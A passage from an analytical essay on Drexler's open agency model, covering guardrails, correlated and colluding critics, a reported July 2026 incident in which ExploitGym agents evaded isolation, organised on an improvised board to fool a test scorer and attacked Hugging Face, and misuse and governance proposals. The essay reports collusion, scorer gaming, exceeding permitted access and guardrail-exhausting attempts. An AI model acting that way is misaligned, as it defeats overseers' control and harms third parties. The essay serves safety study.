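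Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a predictor with no goals can become part of an agent, just as a language model can when a program repeatedly asks it for the next step and carries out the answers. Such a program would still search for whatever works, so it could arrive at the cancellation penalties just as the original planner did.

The Guardrail would have to stop it, and it blocks only the harms its designers have specified. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm which could withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". Their theorem doesn't require such a definition because it covers only the Predictor, but an agent built around the Predictor might need one. The agent could also keep trying until the Guardrail made a mistake. If the Guardrail wrongly passed one harmful plan in 100,000, an agent submitting only harmful plans would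 get one through after about 100,000 attempts, which might not take an AI system long. The company could reduce this risk by having a person investigate after a few rejections. *AI Safety* likewise treats Scientist AI as one layer that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

Nobody has yet shown that Scientist AI can compete with ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could use the same architectures, data and computing power without losing information, since the labels only add to the text. But they haven't tested this, and they claim it would be accurate only if it had enough data and computation. The Scaffold can search databases and run simulations, but developers can't train the Predictor on the results of its own actions in the world. Gwern considers this kind of training one of the main advantages agents have. LawZero (2026) announced in September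 that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for researchers and computing, so LawZero should be able to test the idea at a much larger scale.

As a critic in the battery factory, a Scientist AI would only have to predict the effects of other systems' plans well enough to catch the harmful ones, not match the best agents at every task. Catching them could still be very difficult if the planner were much more capable than the critic, because the harmful plans that remained would be the ones whose effects are hardest to predict.

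## Risks that arise between components

A system can fail even if each of its components would pass every test by itself. In the battery factory, three critics might overlook the same fire risk because they were trained on the same data. A planner and a monitor might cooperate to hide a delay. A mistake in the ground survey might spread into the foundations, the budget and the schedule. The components might also work together towards something that nobody asked for.

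### Critics that miss the same flaw

The managers rely on critics to identify dangerous plans. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of serious flaws. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same flaw in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases.

Now suppose that for 30% of flaws, all three depend on the same outdated guide to battery fires, so they either all catch the flaw or all miss it. That gives 30% of their misses a shared cause, and the chance that all three miss a flaw becomes

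(0.3 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 0.001) ≈ 3.1%.

Each critic performs as well as before, but about 30 times as many flaws get past all three. The failure occurs between the critics and the managers, who mistakenly treat three approvals as three separate pieces of evidence.

Adding more critics that use the same guide can't bring the figure below 3%. Replacing one of the three with a critic that misses 30% of flaws, but makes its mistakes independently, would cut it to 1.1%. A mediocre critic that differs from the others can therefore be more useful than another copy of an excellent one. This is a good reason for Drexler's recommendation to use diverse and independent evaluators.

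Critics can also miss the same flaws without having anything in common, because some flaws are hard for any critic to find. Suppose that 90% of flaws are easy to find and each critic misses 1% of them, while the rest are so subtle that each critic misses 91%. Each critic still misses 10% overall, but all three miss about 7.5% of flaws, even if they come from different companies and never communicate.

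The routing studies indirectly measure how often real models fail on the same requests. The perfect router in *The Capability Frontier* would still leave 46% of the best single model's errors uncorrected. If each answer is either right or wrong, every other model in the pool also failed on those requests. A critic from another developer would therefore often help, but all the alternatives may also fail on a large share of the requests that a strong model gets wrong.

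ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI reports that every model tested failed the same 198 of the 898 tasks, even after many attempts. Many of those tasks are probably impossible, so this overlap in failures reflects the test more than the models.

### Why Drexler thinks collusion is fragile

Collusion would break the separation between the component that makes a plan and the components that check it. If the critics leave a danger out of their reviews to help the planner, the managers receive reviews that look independent but aren't.

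Drexler argues in chapter 20 of the 2019 report, and again in a 2022 essay, that developers can prevent components from colluding. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the chapter and adds that Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. Drexler allows that each component might be far more capable than people and willing to deceive them, and asks what would stop the components from cooperating. The chapter concerns systems that answer questions, including requests for plans, so it doesn't directly cover agents that act.

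Suppose 20 critics can all see a danger hidden in a plan, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 88% if they decide independently, but only 10% if they always decide alike. Extra critics make collusion harder only if they differ and a single report is enough to expose the danger.

Drexler's list has six conditions. Some of them survive when one model fills every role.

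| Condition that makes collusion harder | Why it helps | If one model fills every role |
|---|---|---|
| Many components | More of them have to cooperate | The numbers are there, but the copies may all decide alike |
| One defector can ruin the plot | Partial cooperation isn't enough | Can hold, if every critic can reach the managers directly |
| Different histories and opposed aims | Some components gain by exposing others | The copies share their training, though developers can give them opposed instructions |
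| Limited communication | Components can't easily agree on what to do | Can hold, but copies may need fewer words to understand one another |
| Single decisions, with little view of what others do | Components can't reward or punish one another later | Can hold, if developers wipe each copy's memory between tasks |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Components can't be sure what the others know | Weak, because the copies learned the same facts |

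A company that uses one model everywhere loses much of the protection that comes from differences between models, though it can keep the conditions that depend on the surrounding system. Buying the critics from another developer would restore some of that protection.

Drexler also argues that developers have ordinary reasons to want these conditions. Competing proposals improve quality, limiting connections avoids unwanted dependencies, and a fixed model gives stable results. If he is right, developers give up little to get much of the protection, so competition is less likely to make them drop it.

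The usual objection is that if 20 systems much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, they will find a way to do it that their designers didn't foresee. They might not need to communicate, since each could predict how the others reason and cooperate if it expects them to do the same. This is most plausible for copies of one model. The objection assumes that the components have aims that last beyond the present task, because a critic whose only aim is to find faults in one plan gains nothing from a bargain.

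In at least one setting, software can learn to cooperate without exchanging messages. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites economic research in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. The algorithms set prices repeatedly and could see the results, and Drexler lists repeated, visible decisions among the circumstances that favour collusion. The research supports his list, but it also shows that cutting off messages isn't enough to prevent collusion.

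### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It intended each to work alone, without internet access, but many found one another, and hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings come from six days of work at OpenAI by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

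According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live service, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed credentials and a limited amount of internal data. The attack faded early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

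OpenAI's report describes agents looking for the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because many agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

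The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected useful results and tended to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

### Collusion without Drexler's conditions

Most of the conditions that Drexler thinks prevent collusion were missing. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and they had the same goal. They worked for days and could watch one another's progress. They also had so much in common that they often understood messages that seemed to the investigators to contain too little context.

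The attack didn't need all of the many agents to cooperate. An agent that made a discovery could post it for everyone, and another agent's refusal to take part wouldn't undo it. Having more agents therefore makes trouble more likely. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way past a safeguard, and their attempts are independent, 1,200 agents have about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds.

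The result of OpenAI's test counts heavily against the idea that having many AI systems makes people safer. It counts less against an open agency, because the test had few of an open agency's other parts. The arrangement was much closer to a swarm, since no person chose among the agents' plans and no independent critic had to approve an action before an agent took it.

OpenAI later tried adding such a critic. Its coding product has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission, and blocks a risky one or asks the user. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In a separate experiment, the product's usual instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. Both results are preliminary and come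 from OpenAI itself. The agents in the old records had no chance to respond to the reviewer. If they had, they might have tried to fool it, since they put enormous effort into fooling a scorer in July.

The incident still exposes a weakness in Drexler's design, which relies on developers to limit communication. OpenAI had tried to do this, but the agents got around the limit through a shared service they needed to install ordinary software. The battery factory would have many such shared places, including the project files, the purchase records and the maintenance log, and any of them could carry messages the managers never intended.

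Wiping a component's memory may also achieve less than Drexler hoped. A reset could return an agent to an earlier state, but its messages would stay on the board, where it could read them again. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so the work could continue without the first agent. Developers would have to control both the components and every place where components can leave information.

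OpenAI thinks the habit began with legitimate teamwork. It trains its models to share work through an official tool, and some learned to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Training then reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. This is a problem for open agencies because their components have to cooperate on ordinary work. Developers would need to train them to use only the official channels, and then test whether they do.

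### How a mistake gains authority

Handoffs can reduce performance, as the ledger experiments showed, and they can also make a mistake look better established than it is. Suppose the ground survey for the factory gives the wrong depth for the groundwater. The foundation designer uses the figure, the purchasing system orders concrete to match, and the scheduler sets the dates. A critic who compares the four documents will find that they agree, because the other three all depend on the survey. This is the kind of shared cause that lets three critics miss the same flaw, and a critic can avoid it only by checking the water depth at the site.

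The agents in July made a mistake like this. Within hours of founding the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer that the test expected for any task. They didn't rely on this method because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had found the answer. The board's founder told its successor that the scorer was strict, and the successor organised hundreds of agents to get past the check. But OpenAI had never included that check, and the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Much of their later effort, and their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, rested on a false assumption about the scorer.

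Reviewers can also adopt the mistakes of the agents they review. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the reviewing copy failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. When they had another copy check the case, it suggested that the first review might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

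A second opinion from the same model made this review worse. The investigators found no case in which Sol lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. They also think reading the transcripts may have made Sol more inclined to side with the other agents. An open agency that shows its critics all of the planner's reasoning could have the same problem. Giving some critics only the plan and the original evidence would reduce it, but those critics would miss clues in the reasoning.

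Information also got lost between people at OpenAI. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. Responders found the activity again on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed several weaknesses and replaced the affected software, which erased the old board. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand that the agents were communicating, or what it meant. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. People make the important choices in an open agency, but they can act only on the information they receive.

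### A goal that nobody assigned

An open agency can come to pursue goals that people's prompts didn't give it, even if every component starts with a harmless task. OpenAI told each agent to break into one test program by one permitted route. The agents also studied the scorer and set up an organisation, though nobody had told them to do either.

A few agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others, which often divided it and passed it on. During its active periods, the founder's successor sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. The agents also created mailboxes, named owners for shared files, and made rules for asking one another to stop.

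Some of the agents' rules worked surprisingly well. When an important shared file disappeared and its owner didn't reply, another agent looked up how long other agents had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. But a different agent announced a riskier step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, which was too short for anyone to respond. These rules look like the checks in an open agency, but they made the agents answerable only to one another.

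Agents took risks for the group, which is the clearest sign that they had a common aim. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard to take part. But one agent removed its own experiment shortly before it finished because it decided the risk to its score was too high. Many of the other agents had little to lose because their tasks were impossible.

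The agents had similar problems and a habit of helping one another, and the board let them combine their efforts, so neither report's account requires them to have shared a hidden goal from the start. Their collective agency was modest and faded once the main coordinators stopped running. Hugging Face still faced an organised attacker, and examining any one agent's instructions wouldn't have revealed the attack.

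Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They are less sure how much of the coordination helped, since the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period. Testing agents one at a time would have missed both the extra ability and the behaviour that came with it.

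### General ability spread across many agents

In a paper published in December 2025, seven months before the attack, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. For example, one agent could search for company filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator combines the results into a financial report that none of them could produce alone. If there were enough agents and they could easily find and hire one another, the network might eventually do everything a general agent could.

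They cite Drexler's services as a forerunner of this idea. Drexler mostly presents the services as something people direct, while Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about a network that nobody designed, whose abilities might grow without anyone noticing. A single AGI would have a developer who could test it, but a patchwork might have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems beyond any member's ability, and for clusters that keep working closely together.

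The patchwork could also include people. The agents might set the objectives themselves and hire an engineer to inspect a site or a lawyer to sign a document. This would reverse the roles in an open agency, because AI systems would choose the plans and people would do the bounded tasks. The number of people involved is therefore a poor test of whether people are in charge.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards: rules for a controlled market for agents, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and laws that make owners responsible. They call for prototypes that begin with narrow uses. The July incident gives some evidence about rough equivalents of a few of these safeguards, though it wasn't a trial of the proposed market.

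| Safeguard | What it is meant to do | The nearest equivalent in July |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Let agents reach outside systems only through guarded channels | OpenAI had such a barrier, and the agents got through it |
| Verified identity | Give each agent a permanent identity tied to a legal owner | At least 19 agents published keys for signing messages, but tied them to no owner; one agent trusted a signature without checking it |
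| AI judge | Check whether an agent has kept to the terms of its task | OpenAI's reviewer flagged most dangerous actions, but only when OpenAI ran it afterwards |
| Monitoring by trained people | Notice unusual group behaviour and intervene | Staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue |
| Interruption | Stop agents and all the work they have passed on | The attack faded when many agents stopped, though the investigators don't know what stopped them |

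Other proposals borrow from finance. Circuit breakers would slow or halt the market when activity rises suddenly. A small tax on each exchange would discourage agents from flooding the market with messages. An agent might also have to pay a deposit before an important task, which it would lose if it misbehaved. If overseers catch one violation in ten, the deposit has to be at least ten times what a violation earns. Even a deposit that large may not deter agents that will sacrifice their own task for the group, as some did in July. The penalty would therefore have to fall on an owner who cares about the money.

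Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers protect people well only if they fail for different reasons. The arithmetic is the same as for the three critics. In July, one shared software service gave the agents both a place to exchange messages and a route to the internet, so two barriers failed for the same reason.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that many agents may be easier to govern than one AGI, because people can regulate the exchanges between agents but can't easily see inside a single mind. This advantage depends on someone inspecting the exchanges in time. In July nearly all the exchanges were in one place where people could read them. But the three investigators needed six days and about $400,000 worth of computing to reconstruct the events, and they did this weeks after the attack had ended.

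Careful agents may also lose business to careless ones, because safety checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates, which they hope customers would pay extra for. They concede that this is difficult, because it is sometimes impossible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

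## What happens if others build the agent or misuse the services

Even if the battery company runs a careful open agency, it is exposed to the systems its competitors and enemies run. Drexler accepts this in the 2019 report. The problem follows from his own model, because a collection of services that can develop any new AI system on request can also develop a dangerous one. He counts "the service of building unaligned AGI agents" among those it could provide.

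Such an agent would exist because somebody chose to build it, so he classes building one with other deliberate misuse. This makes much of the danger a problem for policing rather than engineering. Chapter 14 also covers harms that may be legal, such as addictive games and messages that appeal to people whether or not they are true. These are hard to prevent because the people they hurt welcome them.

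The essayist Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, takes Drexler to assume that someone will eventually build the agent, "if only for the lulz". Alexander expects stronger pressure to build it. A service that learns from past attempts and shows its plans to a person might make a paperclip factory 10% more effective, but an agent that could find entirely new strategies would be worth more, so people will want one. Alexander writes that he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees.

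### Whether open agencies could stop a hostile agent

Bostrom used "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking or strategic planning, in which one agent far exceeds the rest of the world combined. Drexler points out in chapter 31 that great ability alone doesn't give an agent a superpower. A system that hacks far better than any human has no special advantage if the defenders' systems are just as good. The danger from a hostile agent therefore depends on what systems everyone else already has when it appears.

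In chapter 32, Drexler describes how defenders could prepare. Some AI systems would design attacks while others designed defences in simulations. The simulations would favour the attackers' methods but give the defenders far more resources. Governments would then put the winning defences in place before anyone built the agent. They would watch laboratories, machines and materials closely enough to know the most damage an untrusted group could do, and keep enough force ready to stop it. Drexler notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security.

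Early deployment matters more than total resources. Suppose a hostile agent starts with a thousandth of the defenders' computers and doubles its share every hour by breaking into new ones. It catches up in about ten hours. If better-secured computers slow the doubling to once a week, it takes about ten weeks, which gives people time to meet, argue and act.

A commenter on Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model* doubted that an open agency could decide fast enough to defeat a hostile AGI. Another replied that AI systems could evaluate the plans, so the whole process could run in real time, using perhaps 10 to 20 times the usual computation. The first commenter then withdrew the objection, saying they had "completely misunderstood" the design and had thought people approved each decision.

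They withdrew it too quickly, because the agency is open only when people choose among the plans. A defence that evaluates and acts by itself may be fast enough, but it gives up that safeguard. The best compromise is for people to choose the rules beforehand and let the system act within them. That could work well for cutting an infected computer off from a network, since someone can reconnect it later. It would be much more dangerous for weapons. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) recall in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that in 1980 American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. A defence built to respond within seconds might have acted before they could do so.

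The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) objects more broadly in *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks "good" AI could perhaps contain hostile agents, but only if people gave it "huge authority", and then they would lose control anyway. Drexler would divide that authority among many bounded services. This helps if the services really are independent, but they would still have to act together, quickly and across borders. The July attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a group of unsupervised agents can behave.

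The defence also depends on careful organisations having advanced services well before careless ones. This is more likely if powerful AI needs expensive hardware, because then only large companies and governments can build it. Even so, one of them might get far ahead. One reader of the 2019 report imagined the United States making a secret advance in chips, after which no other country could run comparable systems or deter it. Drexler allows for something like this in chapter 34, writing that fast progress with private tools could open wide gaps between competitors. The same reader asked what would happen if everyone's AI advised that whoever attacked first was certain to win, in which case equal abilities wouldn't keep the peace.

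Drexler conceded in 2023 that effective defence may require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve. His later essays argue that advanced AI would make coordination more attractive. Suppose two countries each hold half of today's resources, and AI could multiply the total a thousandfold. If they share the gains equally, each gets 500 times today's total. A country that gambles on dominance gets 900 times today's total if it wins and keeps what it has now if it loses. If it valued every unit of resources equally, it should gamble when its chance of winning was above 56%. Drexler instead assumes that each doubling of resources is worth the same, which raises the threshold to 92%. He doubts that any country could justifiably be so confident.

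This argument addresses greed well but fear less well, because a country may gamble out of fear of what its rival could do with 500 times today's resources. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* acknowledges that abundance doesn't provide security. It proposes that countries build defences that are hard to use for attack, and let one another check for particular threats without revealing everything else. For example, software could remove unrelated secrets from the records inspectors see, and some records could be opened only with the consent of several parties.

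Drexler suggests that analysts can prepare these plans now and leaders can adopt them later, once their current policies are clearly failing. Adopting them late is hard to reconcile with chapter 32, where the defences have to be in place before the agent appears. He expects advanced AI to make building the defences very fast, but whether that is fast enough depends on how much warning people get.

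### Who does the steering

An open agency serves the people who choose among its plans. A system that follows their choices perfectly will help them poison a river or seize a country if they want to.

Aguirre gives the example of a person who wants new chemical weapons. Today they would need a lot of money, a team of chemists, and some way to persuade the team to do something plainly illegal. Capable, obedient AI could remove all these obstacles. Aguirre thinks improving current safeguards may be enough to prevent this, as long as companies control access to their systems. When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can usually remove the safeguards. Drexler expects services to help detect and stop people who misuse AI too, but this again depends on the defenders being prepared.

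Even honest users may not benefit equally. Alexander describes Christiano's worry that AI will be better at measurable goals, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving readers something worthwhile. A company could then steer its services very precisely towards profit, while the people it affects would have much less success using AI to improve their lives.

The same obedience could help a small group take or keep power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence gave people some influence over even the worst regimes in history. If AI components did those jobs, a ruler would need far fewer willing helpers. An open agency made of obedient components would not refuse to help such a ruler, though a unitary agent with good values might.

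The checks inside an open agency offer little protection here. Independent critics and monitors protect the owner from a bad planner, but the owner can replace any critic that objects. To protect everyone else, people the owner can't dismiss have to control some of the checks. Aguirre describes one way to do this with computer chips that run a model only while they keep receiving signed permissions. The chips could require signatures from several separate authorities, so no company or government could run the system alone. In chapter 34, Drexler mentions the related option of dividing complementary abilities among organisations so that they depend on one another.

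These protections also have drawbacks. If several authorities must all agree, any one of them can block a useful defence, and spreading AI more widely to prevent a monopoly puts it within reach of more criminals. Aguirre would keep strong controls on the most capable systems and spread the benefits in other ways, through publicly owned AI, a fund that pays citizens dividends from AI companies, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

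A fair comparison of the two designs has to include harm from misuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that an open agency cuts the chance that people lose control of AI from 10% to 2% but raises the chance that a small group seizes power from 3% to 8%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster falls only from about 13% to about 10%, because the added risk of misuse cancels much of the gain in safety.

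A well-meaning unitary agent wouldn't necessarily leave people freer. A commenter under *The Open Agency Model* preferred open agencies because, in their view, successfully aligned agents would gently take power away from people. Another answered that an aligned agent wouldn't do this to anyone who objected. The strongest reply to that, which was also the first, was that people would then keep their freedom only as long as the agent wished them well.

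### Losing influence without a dominant agent

People could also lose influence without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because both need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

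In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for human work has stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. Most people can influence what companies produce because they have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most of that money will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it.

People might not notice for a long time. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of it fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would still rise by two thirds. Workers might feel richer, even though their spending would shape much less of what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people would struggle to afford necessities.

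The battery factory could contribute to this while following Drexler's design exactly. Suppose AI-run data centres offer twice as much for its batteries as the bus companies do. The planning models propose switching customers, the critics find no fault with the contracts, and the managers approve. If they refused, a competitor might take the business and eventually replace them. The city would have fewer buses even though people had read every plan and made every choice.

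Kulveit and colleagues expect the problem to spread from the economy to politics, which would weaken the usual remedy of voters stepping in. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what citizens want than one that depends on their work. Companies can also spend their growing profits on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions isn't enough. If they are right, people could have steerable components and still be unable to steer their society.

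In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) replies that their account gives technology too much influence and people too little. He borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička says their account describes feedback that makes the problem worse, such as wealth buying political power, but leaves out feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they expect, as when customers empty a sound bank because they believe it will fail, so they might organise against AI long before it could replace them.

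Jedlička is right that a smooth decline with no serious resistance is unlikely. But resistance makes the future harder to predict, not necessarily safer. He expects major conflict, and the side that wants more AI could win. Resistance also works best while people still have something to withhold. Workers can't close a factory by striking if it no longer employs any. His reply is therefore most convincing about the next few years, and it gives people a reason to act before AI has taken over most of their work.

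### Proposals to keep the agent from being built

Governments could try to stop people from building general autonomous agents instead of defending against them, but they would need to define what to forbid. Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face define five levels of autonomy by how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | Possible use at the battery factory |
|---|---|---|
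| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarise the ground survey |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Send a letter to the lawyers or the accountants |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter into it | Look up the price of steel |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Keep contacting suppliers until it has enough offers |
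| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Write and run its own purchasing program |

They would prohibit only the last level, which they describe as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban on everything at that level would cover some of the most widely used AI products, because ordinary coding agents routinely write and run new code. If the ban covered only agents without constraints, a company could comply by putting its agent behind a barrier, but OpenAI's agents got through one in July.

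The level also doesn't measure how capable or general a system is. The ban would cover a simple program that writes and tests small scripts, but not a brilliant planner that arranged a company's affairs using only approved tools. For Drexler's purposes, the planner could be more dangerous.

Mitchell and colleagues base their conclusion on a review of research, products and industry surveys, not on measurements of harm. They find that the risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control, though some benefits, such as efficiency, can also grow. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, and that AGI might help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI if anyone builds it. They recommend clearer levels of agent autonomy, reliable ways to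 override agents and better tests, but they don't propose a law or name anyone to enforce the ban.

Aguirre's proposal is much more detailed. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that answers difficult questions on any subject may be general and intelligent but can't act. Aguirre would allow both under lighter rules but make it very risky for a company to build a system with all three.

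He would do this mainly through liability. A company that built such a system would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if nobody could prove the company had been careless. Its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. The company could escape these stricter rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Judges could also order dangerous work to stop.

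Liability works less well for the largest disasters. If a company is worth £100 billion and its agent causes £10 trillion of damage, the company can pay for only 1% of it, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Personal liability for executives helps, but not if they think a disaster is very unlikely. Aguirre accepts that liability can't prevent large-scale harm by itself, and also proposes licences whose requirements get stricter as systems become more capable.

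He would also limit computing power. Developers would report systems that used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. He would cap all the computation that goes into an AI system's output at 10²⁷ operations, and its speed while running at 10²⁰ operations per second. Enforcement would rely on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. One company makes the machines needed to produce them, and another produces most of the chips. The chips could be designed to connect only to approved chips, or to stop working when their permission ran out. It would also be possible to check roughly where they were. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a message within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres from the sender.

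The limits would need constant tightening. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved as quickly, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what once took nearly 100 times as many. When he wrote in March 2025, no system had used as much computation as the total limit allowed. Once companies have built systems above a limit, enforcing the limit means taking away products people already use, which Aguirre admits is exceedingly difficult.

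The limits on computing also don't favour either of Drexler's two designs. Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected an output, so a large open agency with thousands of planners and critics could reach the limit as easily as one big agent. Only the liability rules favour the open agency. Aguirre cites Drexler's services as an example of the composite systems he would like to see, and thinks the limits would encourage developers to build them by making very large single models impossible. But he warns that it may be hard to make a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent.

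The most common objection is that a country that stops will lose to one that continues. Aguirre replies that nobody can safely win such a race. The winner would have to stop everyone else from building the same thing, and other governments would see this coming and might attack first. He hopes the United States and China will each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and then agree on ways to check each other. The United States and the Soviet Union made arms agreements after they understood that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker. But Aguirre admits that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing a technology they strongly wanted. He also grants that waiting would delay medical cures, which he calls "a real cost".

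Drexler wants to use superintelligent services to build defences against a hostile agent, while Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence in any form. A strict limit on computing might stop such an agent, but it might also leave the world without the systems Drexler would use against it. That wouldn't matter much if the limit held everywhere, but if one country secretly broke it, the countries that had obeyed would be badly prepared.

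Neither of the main legal measures Aguirre discusses sets the limit he wants. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others, but it exempts military systems and doesn't forbid developing AGI or superintelligence. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report large training runs, but the government had withdrawn it by the time Aguirre wrote. Even while the order was in force, a company could build the agent as long as it reported its large training runs.
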